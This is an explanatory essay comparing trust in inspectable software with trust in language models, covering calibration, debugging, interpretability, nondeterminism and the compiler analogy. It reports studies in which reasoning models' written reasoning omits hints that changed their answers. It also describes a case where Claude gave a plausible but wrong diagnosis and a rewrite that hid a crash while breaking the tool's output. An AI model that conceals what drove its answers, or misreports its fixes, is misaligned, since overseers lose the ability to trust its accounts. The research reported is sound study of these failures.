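# Why people trust inspectable software more than language models, and how fluent, human-like language misleads them

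## What trust means, and how programs and language models produce their answers

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers all study trust in software. The older research deals with autopilots, factory controllers and office programs, which carry out instructions that people wrote in advance. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, much of the work has turned to language models. A language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A chatbot is a language model set up to answer in conversation. People can read an ordinary program, test it piece by piece and usually get the same result when they run it again. They can do much less of this with a language model, yet it answers in fluent prose, often in the first person. Researchers want to know whether people trust inspectable software more,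 whether they do so because they can read and test it, and how much unearned confidence fluent prose produces.

A spreadsheet user who wants to know what £1,000 will be worth after ten years at 3 per cent interest, added once a year, can type =1000*(1+0.03)^10, and the cell shows 1343.92. Anyone who doubts the figure can click on the cell and read the formula. They can also test it by setting the rate to zero, which should return £1,000, or the term to one year, which should return £1,030. If the bank in fact adds interest monthly, the right answer is £1,349.35 and the formula is wrong for this account, but a reader who knows the terms can find the error in it.

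A chatbot given the same question may reply that the money "would grow to about £1,344". The user can redo the sum, rephrase the question, or ask for the working. But the working is also generated text, and it may not show how the chatbot produced the first figure. The user can't click on the figure to see a formula, as they could in a spreadsheet. Many chatbots can now write and run a small program for a question like this, and a user who opens that program can inspect the calculation. Arithmetic is also easier to check than an answer about a clause in a lease, for which the user would need a lawyer or another source.

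### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Users take on trust what they do not check, and researchers define trust in several ways. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), defined it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automatic systems, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the behaviour they call reliance if circumstances allow.

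Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. A clerk may distrust a program but follow its figures because the employer insists. A study that records only what people do, or only what they say, therefore measures only one of the two.

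Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how well the system actually performs, whatever anyone thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues traced the perceived trustworthiness of people to ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See gave three grounds for trusting a machine: performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Users can learn about a program's performance by testing it and about its process by reading its code. Applying the yearly-interest formula to a monthly account is a failure of purpose, because the formula does what its author meant but is used on an account it wasn't meant for. People also infer one ground from another, as when a long run of right answers persuades someone that the mechanism must be sound. Chatbot users have to rely heavily on that inference, since most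 of them can't see the process at all.

This makes the claim that people trust inspectable software more somewhat ambiguous. In Lee and See's account, people rely on trust when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* similarly suggests that, perhaps past a certain threshold, the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust them. Someone who has read a spreadsheet's formula and tried it on easy cases may rely on it with hardly any trust. When they say they "trust" the spreadsheet more, they may mean that using it requires less trust.

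Many philosophers would deny that anyone trusts a spreadsheet. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), held that to trust someone is to depend on their good will, whereas one can rely on someone's habits alone. Kant's neighbours, who set their day by his regular routine, might be disappointed if he slept in, but he would not have let them down. Trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers kept the betrayal and dropped the milder half of the phrase. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, distinguished machinery, which people can rely on, from agents, "natural or artificial", which they can trust. The good will criterion has critics, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming good will, and a confidence trickster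 counts on his victim's good will without trusting the victim.

Psychologists use "trust" in a wider sense that includes trust in machines, as does most of the experimental literature. But even Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party "perceived to act and react with volition". Few people perceive volition in a spreadsheet cell, but a chatbot meets the condition for any user who perceives volition in it, whether or not it has any.

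### Calibration, over-reliance and the weight of advice

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Someone who trusts a system that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A user who believes a chatbot's legal citations because it rewrites letters well has trust of low specificity.

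Over-reliance is the behaviour of following a system's answer when the answer is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and a user accepts 90. At least 20 of the accepted answers must be wrong, because only 70 are right. The user could accept as many as 30 wrong answers, and would accept 27 on average if choosing at random.

A user can accept answers at the same rate that a system gets them right and still not know which ones to believe. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a user who accepts 70 at random will, on average, accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and reject 21 right ones. To judge answers individually, the user needs information beyond the system's overall accuracy.

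Not all writers use these terms in the same way. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) defines over-reliance as trusting a system completely without checking its outcomes, which would include cases where the system happened to be right. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias, a related term, as deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, define trust in ChatGPT as "calibrated reliance". This definition makes it hard to say that somebody trusts a chatbot too much, because it combines the attitude, the behaviour and the match with reality.

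For numerical judgements psychologists have a finer measure than accept or reject. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, receives advice that it is 600 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.25, meaning they moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. The formula also doesn't account for the correct answer. A weight of 1 would be over-reliance if the real distance were 420 km, but good judgement if it were 600 km.

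Averages of this measure can also hide differences between people. In Himmelstein's (2022) two-stage model of advice-taking, people first make a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Those who compromise then make a more effortful decision about how far to move. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half adopted it completely.

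### From instructions and from probabilities

A computer executes a program by following instructions in an order that the program fixes. Each instruction reads some stored values, performs a set operation on them and stores the result. The computer then moves to the next instruction, or jumps to another if a condition holds ("if the balance is below zero, charge the fee"). The interest formula takes three steps. The spreadsheet adds 1 and 0.03 to get 1.03, raises that to the tenth power to get about 1.3439, and multiplies by 1,000. People chose every step and can stop after any of them to look at the number. Large programs run to millions of lines that nobody reads from end to end, but when one goes wrong, people can normally find the step that caused the problem.

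A language model computes probabilities from text. Software first cuts the user's question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then combine these lists with the model's weights, which are often billions of numbers. A training procedure set the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It adjusted them gradually until the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next in its training texts, and further training pushed the model towards answers that human raters or automatic checks approved. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

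If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible, with invented scores of 3 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The software may always pick the most likely one, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "Sydney" comes up about one time in four. Random drawing is one of several reasons why a chatbot's answers vary. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, until it picks a token that marks the end. Recent models often generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before the answer, using the same loop. Developers can attach a search engine or a calculator, but the loop itself has no step that checks whether the sentence is true.

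The code that runs this loop is an ordinary, fairly short program. Someone who has the weights can also read every number in them, but will not find a line that corresponds to "multiply by 1.03" or "the capital is Canberra".

### Deterministic, predictable, inspectable, testable

A system can have some of these four properties without the others, but people tend to praise ordinary software for all four as though they were one.

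A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the starting state are the same. It is predictable if a person can say in advance what it will do with a new input. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of digits and letters, is deterministic but not predictable. Its specification is public and anyone can test it against published examples, but nobody can say what string a new text will give without running the calculation. A program that tosses 10,000 virtual coins using noise from a physical source is not deterministic, because its results can differ from run to run. Yet a person can safely predict that heads will come up between 4,850 and 5,150 times in nearly every run.

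A system is inspectable if a person can read how it produced an output and find the step that caused it. It is testable if they can run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with answers they know to be right. A sealed pocket calculator is testable, but its owner cannot inspect it. A spreadsheet that forecasts the value of a pension in forty years is inspectable, because every cell is visible, but only partly testable. Its user can check the arithmetic, but nobody has the true figure to compare with the forecast.

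A language model can also be deterministic. If the software always picks the most likely token and the arithmetic runs identically each time, the same question gets the same answer, even a wrong one such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. The user still doesn't know why the model gave that answer. A chatbot that picks its tokens at random, however, may be quite predictable on what matters. If asked for the capital of France, it will vary its wording but almost always name Paris.

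None of the four amounts to trustworthiness either. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this for predictability with a manager who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody brings him bad news. A formula with the wrong interest rate is also predictable, but its answers are wrong.

### Three sources of unearned confidence

Fluency is how smooth and well formed a text is. Psychologists use "processing fluency" for how easy a text feels to a reader to take in, which large print or a familiar phrase can increase without changing the content. A text can have both kinds of fluency and still be false. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is as smooth as the correct sentence, and a language model produces both by the same process. When a spreadsheet fails, the error is often visible. If the user types a word where the formula needs a number, the cell shows #VALUE! instead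 of a result. A language model that lacks what it needs for a good answer can still produce a well-written paragraph, so the form of its output gives less warning. How much this misleads readers has to be tested by experiment.

Anthropomorphism means a person attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. A human-like cue is a feature of the system that invites this, such as the word "I", a voice, small talk or an apology. Even a choice of phrase can be a cue. Lee and See mention that software displaying "You should definitely do this" suggests a different personality from software displaying "Perhaps you should do this". A user may also say that a chatbot "thinks" as a figure of speech, as people do of a chess program, so saying it does not prove that the user believes it. If the user does believe it, the chatbot seems to them like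 someone whose good will they can count on, which Baier's account of trust requires and a spreadsheet lacks.

The machine heuristic works from the opposite impression, a quick judgement based only on the fact that the source is a machine. Sundar and Kim, in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), described it as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) lists accuracy, objectivity and neutrality among the traits that machine cues bring to mind. Some associations are less flattering. When Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a scale for it, the labels for machines fell into six sets: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Accurate" and "rigid" describe a calculator fairly well but a language model much less well, because the model learned from what people wrote and may carry their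 biases, as *A multilevel framework for AI governance* warns of systems trained on human behaviour.

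## What can be inspected, tested and repeated in a program and in a language model

An online shop might use the program below to work out what a customer owes. Delivery is free if the goods come to £50 or more after any voucher, and costs £4 otherwise.

```
1  def amount_due(prices, voucher):
2      goods = sum(prices)
3      goods = goods - voucher
4      if goods > 50:
5          delivery = 0
6      else:
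7          delivery = 4
8      return goods + delivery
```

A customer buys items at £30 and £25, uses a £5 voucher and gets a bill for £54. The shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more, so the bill should have been £50. To find the fault, a programmer reruns the program on the same order and looks at the value of "goods" after each line. It is correctly 55 after line 2 and 50 after line 3, so the fault must be further down. Line 4 checks whether "goods" is greater than 50. It isn't, so the computer goes to line 7 and sets delivery to £4. Whoever wrote line 4 typed > where the rule needs >=. Adding that one character corrects the bill to £50, and anyone who reads the code can see that the change affects only orders of exactly £50.

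The search is quick because the program is tiny. In a program of millions of lines it can take days, and some faults are hard even to reproduce. But programmers search in the same way, by checking a value they know how to interpret and ruling out the code on one side of it. This works because somebody gave variables such as "goods" a name and a meaning, so a reader knows what they should contain at each line.

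Suppose the shop gives the job to a chatbot, along with the delivery rule in writing, and the chatbot also bills this customer £54. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can print every number it computes to reach that answer. But the numbers have no names and no specification gives their correct values, so a programmer can't tell a right intermediate value from a wrong one. The weights used to produce the bill are also used when the model translates a recipe. The shop can't correct the model by adding one character, as it could with the program. It could train the model further on delivery examples until it got this order right, but training changes many weights at once, and the shop would need more tests to find out what else had changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its models learn their own strategies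 during training and that its researchers don't understand how the models do most of the things they do.

### What researchers can trace inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing names. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) explains that they look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to a concept, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a recognisable procedure. They test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. For example, if they switch off the components that supposedly copy names, the model should get worse at copying names and otherwise behave much as before.

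Researchers have traced some small procedures in language models to specific components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the text now reads "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". Researchers have also located the circuit for indirect objects, which leads a model to continue "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

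*Circuit Tracing* describes how to graph the steps behind a particular answer, which comes closer to what the programmer did with the bill. The researchers train a "replacement model", which substitutes easier-to-interpret parts for some of the original model's parts, and trace the steps there. The graph therefore describes an approximation, and they must check separately whether the original model works the same way.

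According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and few have led to better performance so far. An explanation may also hold for only one wording of the question. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits one prompt at a time. When the researchers gave a model the Mary-and-John task in several languages, the circuits shared components, but the signals between those components differed by language.

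Software can now locate many circuits automatically, but working out what their components do is still slow. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried giving this work to agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. They assembled 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components and had an agent guess what each component did, then test the guess by intervening. The researchers called the agents promising, and the approach also extended to an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the normal way. The main obstacle was still checking the explanations reliably.

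*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an analysis can identify one real cause of an answer and miss others, that the work grows quickly with larger models and longer answers, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. It treats these as open problems that further research may solve, which seems reasonable for a young field. An analyst trying to explain the £54 bill today might find components that respond to the figure 50 and show that altering them changes the bill. That would be good evidence of a cause, but it wouldn't show whether other components contributed or whether the same ones would matter if the order were worded differently. Someone who has read the program's eight lines can answer both questions about the program.

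### Whether a model's written reasoning reports what caused its answer

Most users would read the reasoning that a model generates before its answer, which is easier. This reasoning can look like the values that the programmer printed out, which were part of the program's calculation, but it is more generated text. It influences the answer because every new token depends on the ones before it, but it may leave out other influences. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes an arithmetic example in which Claude first settled on the number that the calculation should reach and then worked out steps that led to it.

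Researchers can measure such omissions by planting a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 academic questions and six kinds of hint, such as attributing the wrong answer to a professor or presenting it as leaked. Across 41,832 runs, when a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study with the same kinds of hint had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The percentages depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spread over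 12.9 percentage points.

The answer usually reveals less than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a search of 10,506 responses that gave the hint's wrong answer, using keywords such as "professor" or "leaked". Keywords appeared in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases, in the reasoning alone in 55.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Keyword matching is crude because it misses paraphrases, and some of the keywords, such as "pattern" and "source", could easily appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Still, on these counts, a person who read only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

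Training can make the omissions rarer. *CRoS* (2026) compares seven versions of this kind of training on a number puzzle. Every model gave the hinted answer, 0, instead of the correct answer, 1, but the model trained with the CRoS method wrote that the next number "should be 0 to match the provided answer", which would warn a careful reader. In all these experiments, though, researchers planted the cause and knew to look for it, whereas nobody planted the cause of the £54 bill. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the working does produce the answer, but many questions don't translate into code.

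### What a passed test says about a program

Testers can learn a lot about a program without tracing a fault through it, as long as they know the right answers. They call the source of those answers the test oracle. For the shop's program, the oracle is the written delivery rule plus some mental arithmetic.

After correcting line 4, the programmer would normally keep the order that exposed the error as a regression test, which a computer reruns after every later change to the code. If a colleague adds express delivery and types > again, the test fails that day, before a customer gets the wrong bill.

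A passed test can also be evidence about orders the tester didn't try. In the corrected program, every order with goods of £50 or more runs through the same lines, which add up the prices, subtract the voucher, set delivery to zero and return the total. A tester who has read the code and seen the right total for a £60 order has good grounds to expect the right totals for £61 and £900 orders, because no line treats them differently. Testers therefore pick an order or two from each such class and add some at the boundary, here £49.99 and £50, where programmers often make mistakes. They couldn't test every order, since two items priced under £1,000 already allow about ten billion combinations of prices.

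The shortcut depends on picking the right classes. Tests with orders of £20 and £60 would both have passed on the faulty program. The corrected program still has a fault that none of these tests would catch: an empty basket costs £4, because line 7 adds the delivery charge even when there is nothing to deliver. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. To show that it has none, people have to be able to read the code and reason about it.

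### Testing a language model by sampling

With a language model, testers can't tell which inputs it will handle the same way. If the chatbot bills a £60 order correctly, it will probably bill a £61 order correctly too, but they can't point to a line of code that guarantees it. Customers may also write "sixty-one quid", or mention the order in the middle of a complaint about their last one. Testers can instead try the model on a sample of realistic orders, count the failures and estimate how often it fails, much as a factory tests a sample of its light bulbs.

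If every test passes, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the chatbot fails on a fraction p of orders. The chance that it passes n independent tests is then (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 passes and no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A chatbot that failed on 1 per cent of orders would pass all 300 tests only about one time in twenty. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) derives the exact form of this bound to check by replay whether an AI agent is running the model its operator declared.

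A one per cent limit on the failure rate may be too high, because a shop with 100,000 orders a month could send out nearly 1,000 wrong bills. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 passes in a row. A single failure among the original 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation applies only to orders like those in the sample. If the testers wrote all 300 in tidy English, it is weak evidence about customers who don't write that way. The tests have to be independent, and 300 versions of the same order are closer to one test than to 300. The result also doesn't apply to a new version of the model. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that providers may replace the model behind a name without announcing it, so a shop that rents its model would have to test a new sample from time to time.

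The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a language model's response. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard instructions had a substantial chance of failing when the same instructions were paraphrased, reordered or noisy. Young added hints pointing to wrong answers to prompts, and the models gave the hinted answer in 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, or about three in ten. The rate varied with the kind of hint, each of which was used in some 6,000 prompts. It was about 54 per cent for a supposedly leaked answer, about 34 per cent for a professor's opinion and only 3 per cent for a visual pattern. Some responses would have given the same wrong answer without a hint, though the 3 per cent figure suggests that this explains little of the effect.

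Adding a hint is a bigger change than rewording, because it puts false information in the prompt, and many people would listen to a professor too. The shop's program, by contrast, accepts only prices and a voucher, so a customer who insists that the bill should be £40 cannot affect what happens at line 4.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

The shop's program returns the same figure every time it runs on the same order. A chatbot often gives different answers to the same prompt, mainly because the software draws tokens at random. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how much the draws vary. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.26 at a temperature of 1. That probability falls to 0.12 at a temperature of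 0.5 and rises to 0.33 at a temperature of 2. Dividing by zero is impossible, so developers use "temperature zero" to mean that the software always picks the token with the highest score.

At temperature zero, the same prompt should give the same text, but on most services it doesn't always, partly because of how computers round numbers. A computer normally keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in a spreadsheet. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20, the 0.1 falls beyond the last digit and disappears. So (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives this example. In another of its examples, eight numbers that should sum to zero are added in 10,000 random orders, giving 102 different totals. Language models usually use far fewer digits than a spreadsheet, to save memory and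 time, so they round more coarsely.

Something must then change the order of the additions between runs. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that the graphics chips (GPUs) running these models do many additions in parallel, in an order that depends on how the chip schedules them. Thinking Machines Lab thinks this misses the main cause. In a test in its article, a GPU multiplies the same two large matrices repeatedly, and the results are identical down to the last bit. According to the article, the operations a model needs to generate text don't depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

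It attributes the differences in output to batch size instead. A server processes several users' prompts together, in a batch, to make better use of the chip. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums. It might add 100 numbers in one go when the server is busy and in five groups of 20 when it is quiet, and the totals can differ in the last digit. A user who sends the same prompt at noon and at midnight may get different text because of how many other people were using the service. The server is still deterministic if its input includes everybody's prompts, but each user knows only their own. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a widely used program for running models, accepts the same explanation.

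A change in the last digit usually doesn't affect which token is chosen, because one token is much more probable than the others. It matters when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The runs produced different words at that point, and each continued from its own word. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on four models and several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less.

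### How much the output varies, and what it costs to stop it

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. The company then replaced the routines that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 texts came out the same.

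Variation can affect whether a model's answers are correct, as well as how they are worded. Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three correct answers. On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90 per cent of the same model's answers diverged somewhere in their text, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. Most of the differences in text must have had no effect on whether the answer was correct. With a 32-bit format, only 2.2 per cent of the answers on the larger set diverged.

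The fixes take more time or memory. In a test with 1,000 requests to a small model, Thinking Machines Lab's method took 42 seconds after some tuning, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles both memory use and running time. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 only for the calculation, which uses 34 per cent less memory than the full 32-bit method and keeps the share of divergent answers below 3.4 per cent.

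In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeatability slows a server with many users. Switching on the deterministic mode of SGLang, the program that LMSYS wrote about, cut tokens per second by between 24 and 36 per cent in their tests on large batches of stored prompts. The server slowed even more when just one of 11 simultaneous requests required repeatable output. All 11 had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell from 931 tokens per second in normal mode to 415.

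Their own system generates tokens in the fast, variable way and then checks them for the users who asked for repeatability. The check reruns a fixed number of tokens at a time, so the computer always adds the numbers in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the test with 11 requests, Gond and colleagues got 911 tokens per second, close to the normal rate. They used one fairly small model, so the speed gain may differ for larger ones, but the result suggests that repeatable output need not slow a system much if only some users want it.

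Ordinary software can vary too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes traditional software as giving the same output for the same input, which is true of the shop's billing program but not of all software. Suppose two customers order the last kettle at the same moment. Both requests read a stock of one and pass the check that the stock is above zero, so the shop sells two kettles. If one request had finished a few milliseconds before the other began, the shop would have sold only one. Programmers call this dependence on timing a race condition. Results also change when the data do, as when a program looks up the day's exchange rate.

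A programmer who can record the order of events in a race condition can replay them and find the missing line of code that should have made one customer wait. A repeatable wrong answer from a language model is also easier to study than an intermittent one, but the search for its cause leads to the model's weights rather than to a line of code.

### Testing when the output varies

Variation also makes it harder to decide what counts as passing a test. A regression test that compares a chatbot's reply with a stored sentence will fail whenever the wording changes. Huo and colleagues write that correctness in agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many replies are acceptable and a test has to accept them while still catching real errors. They recommend borrowing methods that software testers already use.

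Property-based testing checks conditions that every acceptable output must meet. For example, the shop's chatbot should never bill more than the price of the goods plus £4, however it words its reply. Metamorphic testing compares outputs with one another. If the customer lists the same items in reverse order, the bill should stay the same, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct amount. A chatbot that wrongly bills £54 both times would still pass this check.

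Testers also have to run the same prompt more than once. If a prompt produces a wrong bill one time in ten, five runs will all miss the fault 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running the tests at temperature zero doesn't solve this if customers will use the chatbot at a higher setting. In a polemic against deterministic inference, Joshi and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate rare but dangerous outputs, because they look at one likely reply for each prompt and ignore the rest. The arithmetic supports them on this point. They would prefer developers to aim for stable frequencies of different outcomes, or for a stable meaning, rather than identical text.

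It remains unclear how many tests are enough. For ordinary code, testers can at least measure the share of lines or branches their tests have run. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, and the developers they describe rely on their own rules, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate for the project.

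## The dispute over whether determinism is what justifies trust

Programmers already accept a lot of code they have never read. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, and hardly anyone reads the result. Many programmers now get their C or Python from a language model, and some ask why they should read that either. This comparison between language models and compilers goes back at least to 2023, and programmers have argued over it on blogs and forums since 2025. The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic and language models aren't, but several people who reject the comparison think this reply misses the real difference.

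### The model as the next compiler

In *LLMs are compilers*, Vivek Haldar proposed that a language model translates English into a programming language much as a compiler translates a programming language into machine code. Programmers once wrote machine code by hand, but few needed that skill after compilers became good. Haldar expects models to become reliable enough that few programmers will need to write in programming languages by hand either.

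Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* recounts how programmers resisted compilers too. Das (2025) recalls this history whenever he has a gut reaction against AI coding, because early compilers also produced bad code and then got better. The history is a fair warning against dismissing models for the errors they make now. But it doesn't settle whether people will be able to stop reading the code that models write, since compiler writers could find and correct the line that caused a bad translation.

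In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar addresses the usual objection by arguing that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. He also argues that much of a modern computer already behaves unpredictably in its details, such as when it clears unused memory or which of several tasks it runs first. A network may corrupt a file during copying, for example, so the sender also transmits a checksum, a number calculated from the whole file. The receiver repeats the calculation and asks for the file again if the numbers differ.

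This works because the check is quick and catches almost any error in the file. Haldar would check a model's code with detailed specifications, tests and human review, and he points out that programmers have the advantage of being able to run it. But their tests catch only the errors somebody thought to test for. Outside programming there may be no quick test at all, such as when a chatbot interprets a lease.

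Pike argues in *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) that models could never be reliable enough to replace compilers, which he thinks need an error rate well below one in a billion. He notes that GitHub, a service where programmers store and build their code, reported 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023. If each job compiled one program and the compiler mistranslated one in 1,000, GitHub alone would produce 15 broken programs an hour. At one in a billion, it would produce one every seven or eight years. But Pike's standard applies to a model that replaces the compiler. A model that writes source code does so once, and people can test the result before a compiler translates it thousands of times.

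### What programmers think a compiler has and a model lacks

In December 2025, the software security firm Trail of Bits set out the case for determinism in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* The firm argues that a compiler's only job is to change a program's form while preserving its meaning. The compiler may choose where the processor stores each number, but changing what the program does is a bug. A language model can produce different code each time, and a request such as "add error handling" could mean several things.

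The firm also tried an unambiguous request. It asked three leading models to translate a short C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three wrote the obvious Python version. C doesn't define what happens when the result is too large for its storage, whereas Python makes room for the larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that the models missed. The example is weaker than it looks, because the two versions agree wherever C defines a result. It also has nothing to do with randomness, since all three models gave the same answer.

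A second example from Trail of Bits is more convincing. A developer ran Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a rewrite, with an explanation that Vendetect's author found plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its tests failed. The actual cause was a pair of files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capital letters, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. Claude's diagnosis would have been just as wrong if it had given the same one every time.

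Isaac Van Doren makes that argument in general terms in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. He imagines a compiler that picks storage locations at random, so that it produces different machine code on every run. The program would still do what the programmer wrote. He also describes a language model set to give the same output whenever it gets the same prompt, and says that anyone who used it for coding would still run into all the usual problems. He sees the difference as "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't". The Java specification has 892 pages on how Java programs must behave, and if one behaves otherwise, somebody can repair the Java software. No such document specifies what code a model will write for a given prompt.

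In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, Alperen Keles (2026) argues that the problem lies in the request, and would remain even if a model never made things up and always delivered a reasonable program. Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that "charges £4 for delivery but nothing over £50". The owner hasn't said whether to subtract vouchers first, whether exactly £50 counts, or whether an empty basket costs £4. Those three choices alone allow eight different programs, and the owner may not notice which one they got until a customer complains.

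Compilers also make choices for the programmer, such as where to put code in memory, but the language's definition allows only choices that preserve the program's specified behaviour. This rule covers only what the programmer wrote, so if they type > when they meant >=, the compiler translates the mistake faithfully.

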